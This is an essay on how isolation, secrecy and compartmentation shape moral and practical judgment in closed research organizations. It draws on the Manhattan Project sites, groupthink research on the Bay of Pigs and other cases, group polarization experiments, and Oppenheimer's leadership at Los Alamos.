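# How isolation affects judgment inside closed research organizations

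## Kinds of isolation and kinds of judgment

A closed research organization is one whose staff may not freely share their work with outsiders. Most of the familiar examples are weapons laboratories, and many of their habits go back to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), that project set the pattern for secret government programs during and after the Cold War. Today the companies that build the most advanced AI models also keep much of their research secret.

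Observers have long suspected that working in a closed research organization affects people's judgment. A group that hears little from outside may talk itself into a bad plan, come to accept things it would once have refused, or stop noticing a danger that a visitor would see at once. Being left alone may also help the group think more clearly.

The effect of isolation on judgment is hard to determine because "isolation" covers several conditions that usually occur together. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Manhattan Project scientists designed the bombs, stood on a remote mesa behind two fences. Censors read the mail, families lived inside the outer fence, and nobody could simply resign and go home. If the scientists there judged something badly, any of these conditions might explain it, as might the war or the time pressure.

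### Five forms of isolation

Remoteness is physical distance from other people and places. At an Antarctic research station in winter, for example, the weather prevents travel for months, so a crew member who wants to leave early has to wait. Remoteness once also meant losing contact with people elsewhere, but it rarely does now. *Human social isolation and stress* (Tonon, de Abreu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 28 studies of isolated people, notes that Antarctic crews can usually reach family and friends by phone, email and video call, though the connection sometimes fails.

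Secrecy means rules that stop information from leaving the organization, and it does not require distance. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, was in the middle of the University of Chicago campus, but its staff could not discuss their work with university colleagues, friends or families, according to the Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab*. The only spouse exempted was the wife of Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge. He called himself "one of those who must talk over important problems with his wife" and got her a security clearance.

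The staff of a secret laboratory may still be allowed to read and hear what they like, but secrecy limits the criticism they receive, because outsiders cannot criticize a plan they have never heard of. The psychologist Irving Janis called a deciding group's lack of contact with outside information and criticism "insulation", and secrecy is a common cause of it. Secrecy rules are also a poor guide to how much information gets out. Manhattan Project officials opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and two scientists at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other.

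Compartmentation means rules that stop information from passing between parts of the same organization. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, applied such rules strictly. Its administrators gave the 10,000 young women who ran the separation machines no clue what they were working on, according to the National Park Service. Several remembered coworkers who vanished from their jobs, often after being too curious. A worker who knows only her own task cannot object to the project's purpose or warn the next building about a hazard she does not know it has.

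Social enclosure means having one's friends, housing, family life and standing mostly inside the organization. Oak Ridge is also a good example of this. Security officials wanted to keep workers as separate from the general population as possible, so the Army built them a town with schools, churches, shops and a movie theater (Department of Energy, *Oak Ridge Town Site*). Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, writes that there was no real division between work and life at the project's sites, and that even recreational sports were part of the secrecy regime at Oak Ridge. When colleagues are also neighbors and teammates, an argument at work can also affect their lives outside it.

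Costly exit is a situation in which leaving means losing money, career, home or the right to speak. In late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat decided that Germany would not get a bomb and that he should stop working on one. He had to apply for permission to leave Los Alamos, and security officers confronted him with a dossier, most of it invented, that cast him as a Soviet spy. They let him go on condition that he give a family reason instead of his real one, and he had to promise to cut off contact with his former colleagues. The mathematician Lamperti (2012) tells the story in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, drawing on a biography of the laboratory's director. Younger Americans also risked being drafted. When suspicion fell on Rossi Lomanitz, a student of the director, the Army general running the project took away his draft deferment and had him sent to the Pacific, Wellerstein writes.

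One form of isolation tends to lead to another. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* explains that the project's managers picked Los Alamos and Oak Ridge partly because their geographic isolation made secrets easier to keep. A remote site needs housing, and housing inside a fence produces social enclosure. Every worker also signed a pledge of silence, which made it harder to leave in protest. Historians can therefore seldom find a place that had just one of the five forms.

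### Three outcomes

Judgment also has several parts. The quality of a group's decisions depends on how well it searches for options, uses the information its members hold and prepares for things going wrong. Results alone are a weak guide to the quality of a decision, since luck also affects them.

Moral drift is a gradual change in what members accept as right, which they do not notice or decide on. A weapons scientist who hears the arguments and concludes that deterrence is justified has changed her mind rather than drifted. Another scientist who realizes after ten years that the work no longer troubles him, but cannot say when that changed, has drifted, even if his new view is correct.

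Risk perception is how likely and how serious people think a danger is. It differs from willingness to take a risk, since a crew may fully understand a hazard and still accept it. The concern is a group whose estimate of the danger falls while the danger stays the same.

Janis's definition of groupthink, in which a group's wish for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives, came close to covering all three. He described a decline in "mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgment" (quoted in Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco*, 1993). He expected the three to decline together, but that is an empirical claim and could well be false. A laboratory might solve hard technical problems while its staff lose sight of what the work is for, and a crew that quarrels over trifles may still read the weather accurately.

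### The places

Wartime Los Alamos was the Manhattan Project's design laboratory. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered to General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who commanded the project. Los Alamos grew to about 6,000 people by 1945, according to the National Park Service. Until the fall of 1944, its residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies.

The Chicago Met Lab did early research on reactors and plutonium, and about 2,000 people worked there during the war, according to the Nuclear Museum. They lived in a large city, much as other academics did. The laboratory's part in the project shrank from 1943, and by March 1945 almost every division had lost a fifth or more of its staff.

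Oak Ridge was more an industrial site than a laboratory. It held the uranium plants, a pilot plant for plutonium and, from the summer of 1943, the project's headquarters. With about 75,000 workers and residents, it was by far the largest of the wartime sites.

Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second American nuclear weapons laboratory and a rival to Los Alamos. Its scientists did secret work and went home to ordinary towns within reach of San Francisco. Many stayed for their whole careers, which makes Livermore a better place than the wartime sites to look for slow moral change.

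The Soviet closed cities were counterparts to Los Alamos. Arzamas-16, east of Moscow, housed the designers of the first Soviet bomb and did not appear on Soviet maps. Guards controlled who entered and left, and families lived inside for decades.

Several countries run research stations in Antarctica. An overwintering crew stays at a station through the months when nobody can reach it. These crews are small; the six Antarctic studies that Tonon and colleagues reviewed had 11 to 27 participants each.

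Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Their staff mostly work in big cities and live where they like, but cannot talk freely about unreleased models or the methods behind them.

The six older places had the five forms of isolation in very different mixtures:

| Place | Remoteness | Secrecy | Compartmentation | Social enclosure | Costly exit |
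|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime Los Alamos | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago Met Lab | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Oak Ridge | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Livermore | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Soviet closed cities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antarctic stations in winter | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes (no exit until spring) |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Oak Ridge was less than 20 miles from Knoxville, but the roads were poor. Los Alamos gets a "partly" for compartmentation because its scientists talked fairly freely among themselves, especially at a weekly colloquium, but its technicians could not attend. Groves disliked even that much openness. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that he forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed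 the information.

Antarctic stations publish their science and keep almost no secrets, so they are not closed research organizations. This makes them a useful comparison, because secrecy cannot explain an effect found there.

### Two problems with the evidence

The best-known cases entered the literature because they went badly. Janis built his theory mainly on American policy disasters, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis. Esser (1998) found in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that much of the later case research had reanalyzed the same five failures.

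Suppose a historian studies ten secret projects that ended in disaster and finds that all ten discouraged outside criticism. If ninety successful secret projects discouraged it just as firmly, the habit doesn't explain the disasters. Aldag and Fuller conclude that a theory drawn only from fiascoes cannot identify even the causes of fiascoes. They add that people who know a group failed tend to infer that it worked badly, and will find signs of this when they look.

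Writing about secret science leans the same way. Wellerstein listed eight stock stories about Manhattan Project secrecy, including that it was absurd, tragic or corrupt, and observed that nearly all are negative. Historians have much less to write about when a closed laboratory does competent work for decades and harms nobody.

The other problem is the lack of comparison groups. In a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official inquiry according to whether they pointed toward groupthink or away from it. Twice as many pointed toward it as away. They conceded that the faults they had found might fit any theory of poor decision making, and that they had no comparison group to check this against. Aldag and Fuller report that when the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases, including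 the successes, he found strong cohesion (members' wish to belong to the group and stay united) and an outside threat in every one, so neither factor could distinguish the good decisions from the bad.

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, but researchers have run few of them. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink since Janis published the theory, and Esser found only one laboratory study that looked at insulation.

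Summer parties in Antarctica are in much better spirits than winter crews, but Tonon and colleagues point out that season, crew rotation and time outdoors differ along with the length of the stay. Stations also choose and train their crews carefully, so the results probably understate how strongly other people would react. These studies measure mood, sleep and stress far more often than judgment, so any conclusion about decisions requires a further inference. Among the weapons sites, Los Alamos and Chicago come closest to a matched pair, since they shared a project and its secrets, but they differed in workload as well as remoteness.

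### Three views

Because the evidence is so thin, informed people still disagree about what isolation does. Those who follow Janis hold that a group without outside critics comes to value agreement over accuracy, so its mistakes, including moral ones, go uncorrected. Others, relying mostly on the experiments, think leadership and procedure matter more. They argue that a group, isolated or not, goes wrong when its leader pushes a favored answer and it has no orderly way to consider alternatives. Defenders of seclusion reply that keeping outsiders out can let members speak frankly with each other. Oppenheimer made roughly this trade when he accepted tight controls at the fence so that discussion could be free inside the laboratory.

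## The case that isolation spoils judgment

People who think isolation spoils judgment believe it can happen to capable people. Janis, in *Groupthink*, pointed out that the men who approved the Bay of Pigs invasion were among the most talented ever to serve an American president. He concluded that something in the way they behaved together had stopped them from thinking critically. On this view, isolation keeps away the skeptical expert, the rival or the spouse who would have caught a mistake. Since everyone the members talk to shares the mistake, it comes to look like common knowledge.

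### Janis's model

In Janis's account, certain conditions make a group want too strongly to agree. This produces symptoms that damage the way the group makes decisions, and a badly made decision is likely to turn out badly.

Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, notes that Janis considered at least moderate cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The other conditions are faults in the group's organization and stressful circumstances. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists four such faults from the 1982 edition of Janis's book: insulation, a leader who pushes his own preference, the lack of a methodical procedure for weighing options, and members with the same background and beliefs. Stress can come from an outside threat, when members see little hope of a better answer than the leader's. It can also come from a recent failure, a task that looks too hard,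 or a choice in which every option looks morally wrong.

Isolation therefore contributes to groupthink in two ways in Janis's model. Secrecy and remoteness insulate the group, and social enclosure makes it more cohesive. But Janis treated insulation as only one of several faults and did not claim that it ruins a group by itself. An insulated group whose members barely know each other should be safe from groupthink, though it may err in other ways.

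Janis thought stress makes clever people want to agree because members facing a grave decision prop up each other's confidence. Doubts about whether a plan will work, or whether it is decent, are painful, and unanimous colleagues can make them go away. He distinguished this from fear of the boss. Members who feel accepted, he wrote, are less afraid to speak up, but they also have less to object to, since each has unknowingly come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority favors.

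In the best-known experiment on agreement, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after they had heard other participants, all secretly working for him, give the same wrong answer. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that people made errors less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 36.8 percent under this pressure. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three quarters. One independent voice may therefore be enough to open up a closed group. But Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when they could answer privately, so many of them were only going along in public, whereas Janis had a deeper change in mind.

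### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), 114 of them died and Castro took 1,189 prisoner. President John F. Kennedy had inherited the plan when he took office that January. When he polled his advisers on April 4, none of them voted against it.

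Domsalla, in *Groupthink Precis*, lists six assumptions that Janis identified behind the decision. The account by Bates and Rosenbloom shows how each one fared:

| What the group assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody would know that the United States was responsible | *The New York Times* described the training camp in January, and the cover story for the first air strike collapsed within about a day |
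| Castro's air force was ineffective | The first strike definitely disabled only five of his 29 planes, and others sank the ships carrying most of the ammunition |
| The exiles had high morale and needed no American support | Their leaders expected American forces to step in, and several exile pilots eventually refused to fly |
| Castro's army was weak | He sent 20,000 troops with tanks and artillery |
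| The landing would set off uprisings | None came; the Cuban underground did not know the date, and police rounded up 200,000 people in Havana alone |
| Defeated exiles could escape to the mountains | The mountains were 80 miles away, and swamps surrounded the landing site |

To explain how able people could believe all this, Janis pointed to eight symptoms. In two of them, a group overestimates itself. Kennedy's advisers had an illusion of invulnerability, and kept believing that the American role would stay secret even after news of the plan had begun to leak. They also took their own morality for granted. Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy invited to speak against the plan, thought it illegal and immoral, but Kennedy did not open a discussion after Fulbright spoke.

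Two more of Janis's symptoms of groupthink are forms of closed-mindedness. One is collective rationalization, or explaining warnings away. Janis's clearest example comes from the Vietnam War. Officials predicted in 1964 that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to negotiate. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would certainly do it. The other symptom is a stereotyped view of the enemy. The Bay of Pigs group thought that a few obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and that he was not smart enough to put down an uprising.

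The last four symptoms push members toward uniformity. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, set out strong objections in a memorandum but censored himself in meetings, and afterward "bitterly reproached" himself for it. Kennedy put direct pressure on doubters by letting CIA officials rebut each doubt as it arose. The doubters' silence created an illusion of unanimity, although Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense held widely differing assumptions about the plan. Some members also acted as what Janis called "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger at a party to stop pushing his objections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew that three officials outside the group strongly objected but did not tell the others. Mindguards matter to the argument about isolation because they let a group insulate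 itself even in the middle of Washington.

Janis argued that members who behave this way make seven mistakes when reaching decisions. They consider few options and do not think through all their aims. They neglect the risks of the favored plan and never reconsider options they rejected. They seek little expert advice, attend mostly to facts that suit them, and make no plans for setbacks. At the Bay of Pigs, the only fallback was to escape to the mountains. That had made sense for the original landing site, but Kennedy asked for a quieter one, and nobody told him that the new site had no such escape route.

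The story fits the model closely, partly because Janis built the model from it. Other accounts fit it less well. Janis wrote that Robert Kennedy had been "constantly informed" about the plan, but Bates and Rosenbloom report that he learned of it only a week before the landing. They also describe the president pressing the CIA's planning chief on whether Cubans would support the exiles, and taking Schlesinger aside after the April 4 poll to ask what he thought. The president may have had less trouble asking questions than getting good answers. Esser reports that McCauley, who reexamined Janis's cases, concluded that pressure in this one had produced public agreement without private acceptance. That resembles Asch's experiment more than the sincere change of mind that Janis described.

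Participants and analysts offered several explanations, including that secrecy had kept the experts out. Ermarth reports in *Book reviews of Essence of Decision* that Janis found these explanations inadequate and blamed the pressure for consensus. Janis may have dismissed secrecy too quickly. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff began their own study of how to unseat Castro, unaware that the CIA already had a plan. CIA trainers told the exiles that American help would come, and Kennedy, who had ruled it out, did not know they were saying so. Compartmentation caused both problems, and a franker discussion among Kennedy's advisers would not necessarily have fixed either.

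Eighteen months later, much the same advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis well. Kennedy had changed how they worked, partly by staying out of some of their discussions. Janis inferred that circumstances, not the members' personalities, determine whether a group falls into groupthink. Secrecy alone cannot have been the decisive circumstance, since the advisers deliberated in secret both times.

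### Talking only to the like-minded

Raven (1998), in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, suggested that Kennedy's advisers and the Nixon aides behind the Watergate scandal had both followed a "runaway norm", a shared standard that escalates. Experiments have found a similar pattern in ordinary discussion, called group polarization. Sunstein defines it as the tendency of people who deliberate together to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward.

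James Stoner discovered the effect around 1961, while working on a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He gave management students twelve problems about risk. In one, they chose the lowest chance of success at which someone should leave a secure lifetime job to join a new company. The students answered alone, discussed each problem until their group agreed, and then gave their private opinions again. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their members had at first. Of the private opinions, 39 percent moved toward risk, 16 percent moved toward caution, and the rest did not change.

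Later experimenters found that groups could also become more cautious, for example about whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. Discussion amplifies whichever tendency the members start with. Sunstein gives two explanations, both with strong experimental support. People want to compare well with the rest of the group, so they adjust their position when they learn where others stand. They also hear a lopsided set of arguments, because members who lean one way mostly give reasons for leaning that way.

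Polarization requires like-minded people and a shortage of outside arguments, but not physical distance. Secrecy causes the shortage by limiting discussion to insiders, and socializing mainly with colleagues extends it to dinner and weekends. The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", in which groups of citizens discuss public issues with the help of prepared materials. Sunstein notes that these groups do not systematically polarize, and he attributes this to the setting, where participants do not have to supply all the arguments themselves. Fishkin's groups are also more diverse than most, so the materials may be only part of the explanation.

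*Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 2019) argues that polarization can grow when members who dislike the group's direction leave. A wartime laboratory that refuses resignations keeps its doubters, whereas a company whose doubters can easily find other jobs may lose them and become more uniform. Making it harder to leave could therefore slow polarization, as long as the doubters who stay still speak up.

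Stoner's students were also discussing imaginary dilemmas for which nobody had special training. Physicists arguing about a measurement have evidence that can prove them wrong. The effect should be strongest on questions that evidence can settle only slowly or not at all, such as whether a program is worth its risks.

### The effect of holding secrets

In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, about what new security clearances would do to him. Ellsberg was a military analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets*.

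Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without knowing what officials knew. After about two weeks, he would forget that he had ever lacked the information and start to think that everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong. In the meantime, he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances, because he would listen to their advice wondering, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this exercise is so tiring that people give it up and stop listening.

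He had made a mistake of this kind himself. In the late 1950s, he and his RAND colleagues worked feverishly to counter a forecast Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Secret estimates had predicted several hundred Soviet missiles, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four.

After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy told Schlesinger that he had no trouble overruling experts on the minimum wage, but "you always assume that the military and intelligence people have some secret" (quoted in Bates and Rosenbloom). Outsiders may defer in this way to people with secrets, who may in turn discount what outsiders say, and then nobody challenges the plan.

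In experiments published by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd in 2014, people rated a foreign policy document as better information when they believed it had been secret. This supports Ellsberg's claim that secrecy adds prestige to information, but the experiments did not test whether people with real clearances stop listening. The evidence that they do is mostly Ellsberg's observation of himself, his colleagues and his superiors, published more than thirty years after the conversation. *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review of the memoir in The Nation, questioned how well he understood his relations with other people.

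This mechanism requires only secrecy, so it could affect Kissinger even in Washington, surrounded by journalists, diplomats and former colleagues from Harvard. Compartmentation should make the effect worse, because each additional clearance makes more colleagues' advice seem uninformed.

Clearances may also affect people's consciences. Ellsberg told Kingsbury (2023), in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, that people spend years proving they can keep secrets, until being trusted becomes part of who they are and they lose sight of their wider responsibility as citizens and human beings. He gave this as one reason so few officials who privately think a program is wrong ever disclose it.

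### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura asked how people with ordinary moral standards come to do harm. He argued that people usually hold back because they would think badly of themselves, but that they can switch off this reaction without giving up their standards, a process he called moral disengagement. People may describe the harm in euphemisms, such as "servicing the target", or tell themselves that the cause justifies it. They may put the responsibility on their superiors or spread it over so many people that nobody feels much of it. They may also avoid learning what happened to the victims, or think of them as less than human.

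Moral disengagement differs from moral drift, in which a person's standards change. But someone who relies on the same excuses for years may eventually accept the behavior without them.

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested this in 1975 by having students punish other people's poor decisions with electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the students didn't know that. Some students were personally responsible for the strength of the shocks, while others shared the responsibility with a team. Students also overheard the people they were about to punish described in flattering, neutral or degrading terms. They chose stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility, and a degrading description had an even larger effect. When the description was flattering, the shocks stayed weak whether or not responsibility was shared.

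Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a victim increasingly severe shocks, had already shown that people were more likely to obey when they were farther from the victim. About 65 percent of his subjects gave the maximum shock when the victim was in another room, compared with 30 percent when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate.

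Janis suspected something similar among President Lyndon Johnson's advisers, who chose bombing targets in North Vietnam at regular Tuesday lunches. They scored each target on four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties, and averaged the scores. Janis thought this routine let them feel morally justified because the checklist included civilian casualties, but he admitted there was little evidence for this.

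Compartmentation is the form of isolation that contributes most to moral disengagement, because it divides responsibility and hides the purpose of the work. A woman turning dials at Oak Ridge didn't know what the work was for, so she had no victim to think about. Remoteness contributes when it separates staff from the people their work may hurt, and secrecy stops those people from objecting to the euphemisms used to describe it. Moral disengagement can also happen without isolation, since many open organizations divide responsibility and work far from the people they affect. Nor does isolation always cause moral disengagement, as Joseph Rotblat showed when he left Los Alamos on moral grounds.

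### What to expect if the view is right

If Janis is right, groups in contact with outsiders should decide better than similar but isolated groups, and the gap should be widest in close-knit groups under stress. His theory would be weaker if cohesion made no difference, or if isolated groups decided just as well when they had an impartial leader and an orderly procedure.

Group polarization implies that an isolated group will move further in the direction it already leans. A team of worriers should become more worried, so a closed laboratory that grows more cautious over the years would not refute the view. A group whose opinions moved back toward those of outsiders would be much harder to explain.

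Ellsberg's account implies that secrecy is enough to make people discount outsiders, even in a city. If so, scientists at the Chicago Met Lab should have been as prone to this as those at Los Alamos, and Antarctic crews, who keep almost no secrets, should hardly do it at all. The effect should be strongest in the first few years after someone gains access to secrets.

The two theories differ on where to expect moral objections. Janis's model suggests Chicago, where scientists lived in an ordinary city and had less of their lives invested in the group. Bandura's suggests Los Alamos, where scientists knew more about the project as a whole and could less easily avoid thinking about what the bomb would do.

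Sound technical decisions alongside failing moral judgment would count against Janis, but they would fit Bandura's account well.

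## The case that leadership matters more, and the case for seclusion

Kennedy's advisers deliberated in secret before the Bay of Pigs and again during the missile crisis, but they deliberated well only the second time, after Kennedy had changed how he ran the discussions. People who think leadership matters more than isolation consider this typical. In their view, a group's judgment depends on what its leader wants to hear, how it makes decisions, what it believes its work is for and who controls its members' careers. Isolation often accompanies bad judgment because governments that hide a project also tend to give it a forceful leader, an urgent goal and a deadline.

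Defenders of seclusion go further and argue that isolation can improve a group's judgment, because its members can speak freely to each other. Both camps draw much of their evidence from wartime Los Alamos.

### Pleasing the leader

The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart revised Janis's theory and used the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials under President Ronald Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to Nicaraguan rebels, to illustrate and test his version. Janis had thought that groupthink required a cohesive group. According to Esser, 't Hart argued that it can occur without team spirit if the members have strong ties to their leader. They then engage in "anticipatory compliance", working out what the leader would like and supplying it. Such a leader may never have to push a preference or silence anyone.

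'T Hart also wrote that members of Janis's groups agreed with each other to relieve the stress of a grave decision, whereas the Iran–Contra group was too optimistic about its chances and ignored the risks.

Raven had noticed something similar in the Nixon White House. He mapped the relationships among twelve people involved in Watergate and found little mutual affection. They wanted badly to belong to the group, and loyalty to Nixon held them together. Janis replied that only five of the twelve had made the crucial decisions, and that those five got along.

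If 't Hart is right, contact with outsiders offers limited protection. An adviser can have friends in other professions, read hostile newspapers and still tell the leader what the leader wants to hear, because his career depends on it. Career pressure may have the same effect in open institutions. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, cites the journalist Daniel Greenberg's argument that scientists who want to protect their funding have become less willing to question their role.

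Iran–Contra cannot show that loyalty matters more than isolation, because 't Hart found that the group was also insulated. He also criticized Janis for choosing disasters first and then looking for groupthink in them. According to a McGraw Hill textbook, 't Hart did much the same when he analyzed the Nazi invasion of Holland.

### Experiments on leaders and procedures

Laboratory experiments can separate leadership from other influences, because the experimenter can change the leader and keep everything else the same. In a 1977 experiment that Esser reviews, Flowers trained some leaders to be directive and others to invite discussion. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts available to them, while whether the members were friends made no difference.

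Leana found in 1985 that groups tended to adopt a solution if a directive leader announced it early, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. They were going along with the leader, as 't Hart would expect. Moorhead and Montanari's study partly contradicts this pattern, because its groups considered more alternatives when the leader promoted a favorite. But the laboratory evidence for cohesion is weaker than the evidence for leadership. When Mullen and colleagues combined nine experiments, they found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow also found that leadership mattered in American foreign policy decisions.

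Holding groups accountable for their decisions also seems to help. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld told some groups that they would have to answer for their decision, either individually or together. These groups had more trouble agreeing, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks than groups that were not held accountable. The effect was strongest when members were individually accountable. A second experiment found similar results among men but not among women, so the effect may not be general.

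The jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's drug trafficking trial was a cohesive, insulated group under stress. Neck and Moorhead found five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms. They attributed this mostly to the jury's methodical way of working, but the lack of a leader pushing a verdict may also have helped.

Experimental subjects meet for an hour or two and have no careers at stake. The experiments show that a directive leader can narrow a discussion, but they provide little evidence about anticipatory compliance, which develops over months or years of working for someone.

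### Do open organizations fail in the same way?

If leadership and procedure matter more than isolation, open organizations with the same kind of leadership should make the same kind of mistakes, and some have. NASA was under scrutiny from Congress and the press when it launched Challenger, and Moorhead and colleagues found all eight symptoms of groupthink and a leader who promoted a preferred decision.

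Kent State University is an even more open institution. National Guardsmen shot students there during a protest in 1970, and the university's trustees later decided to build a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial. Hensley and Griffin found seven of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink in the trustees' handling of the controversy. The trustees did not stay in contact with their opponents or cooperate with mediators, and they refused to allow more time for a decision.

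Followers of Janis can fairly reply that both analyses also found that the deciding group was insulated. A public institution can have a small group at the top that hears little criticism, as Kennedy's White House did. These cases therefore show that such failures can happen without secrecy or remoteness, but they do not show that insulation is harmless. A better test would compare groups that have similar leaders and procedures but differ in how much they hear from outside.

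### Oppenheimer's authority

Hardly anyone expected Oppenheimer to be a good director. He had no administrative experience, and one friend said he couldn't run a hamburger stand. When two colleagues pressed him in early 1943 to decide who would be in charge of what, he lost his temper and swore at them. Yet many of the scientists later credited him personally with the laboratory's success. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, tried to explain how he acquired his authority.

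Oppenheimer's leadership at Los Alamos has been explained through the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief in a person's exceptional gifts rather than on rules or rank. The site was partly an Army post, partly a university and partly an engineering works, and its residents disagreed about how to behave there. They needed someone to tell them what was proper, and the scientists turned to Oppenheimer.

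The scientists also helped make Oppenheimer the leader they wanted. He had agreed to put the laboratory under military control and had even taken his Army physical. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists working on radar, told him that scientists would not be free to criticize anyone who outranked them, and threatened to stay out of the project. Oppenheimer took their case to his superiors, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

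In his later book, Thorpe argues that this authority also quieted moral doubts. In late 1944 or early 1945, a young group leader named Robert Wilson called a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilization. Oppenheimer warned him not to hold it, then came and dominated the discussion. He argued that they should work even harder, so that the world would know about the bomb when it set up the United Nations. Wilson recalled that nobody present suggested that the work might be wrong.

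Thorpe also puts much of the blame on the schedule. From October 1944, a siren marked the start and end of work, though many of the staff stayed late into the night. The physicist Bernard Feld remembered that nobody worked less than 15 hours a day, and that the result was "tunnel vision". Groves had hoped compartmentation would keep the scientists' minds on their own tasks. Thorpe thinks the schedule, backed by Oppenheimer's authority, did this far more effectively.

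This differs from the process 't Hart described, because the scientists were trusting Oppenheimer to think about the moral questions for them more than they were trying to guess what he wanted. He also told them that using the bomb might help to end war altogether, which gave their work a purpose that sounded better than winning the war.

But Oppenheimer's influence over them depended partly on their isolation. During the war he was the only person in touch with Washington whom they trusted to represent them. If they had been able to discuss the bomb with officials, journalists or colleagues elsewhere, they would have had other opinions to compare with his. Thorpe's account suggests that isolation can strengthen a leader's influence, but it does not show how persuasive Oppenheimer would have been at an open university.

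The evidence for Oppenheimer's charisma also has weaknesses. Security rules forbade personal journals, and Thorpe and Shapin found no description of it written before the bomb worked. Most of the praise came from physicists, though some physicists disagreed. Oppenheimer at first sidelined Seth Neddermeyer's ideas about detonating the bomb, and Neddermeyer thought him an intellectual snob. The historian Thomas Hughes gives more weight to the Army engineers' experience running large projects.

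### The bargain at Los Alamos

Before Los Alamos existed, scientists at eight universities and laboratories were studying the nuclear reactions a bomb would need. The physicist John Manley spent the summer of 1942 traveling between them to coordinate the work. Strict compartmentation made coordination harder. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago Met Lab, complained that he and his old friend Edward Teller had orders to withhold information from each other, and that this "poisons the discussion" even of subjects they were allowed to talk about.

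David Hawkins, a philosopher who wrote the official history of Los Alamos, recorded that the lack of a single organization in one place seriously hampered even the early work (reprinted in Los Alamos Science, 1983). Manley, Oppenheimer and two senior science administrators recommended bringing the research together on one site.

Remoteness made it easier for Groves to accept more openness among the scientists. Thorpe and Shapin describe the laboratory as one large compartment. Information from the rest of the Manhattan Project could come in when the scientists needed it, but nothing could go out without Groves's approval. Inside the compartment, the scientists could talk to each other much more freely than before.

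The scientists still had to argue about how freely they could talk. In May 1943, the physicist Hans Bethe proposed regular colloquia for the whole staff, and the laboratory's governing board agreed, provided the meetings were carefully supervised. Oppenheimer reviewed the entire program at the first one, and Groves told him he was "disturbed" by this. Groves believed that compartmentation was the heart of security and that it made people work harder by keeping them from satisfying their curiosity about other people's jobs.

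Oppenheimer defended the colloquium on the grounds of effectiveness, morale and security. Under the eventual compromise, only staff with scientific degrees could attend, someone had to vouch for each of them, and discussion of the project's other sites was limited. Teller, who organized the colloquium, objected that such limits were contrary to its spirit, because one of its purposes was to encourage new ideas.

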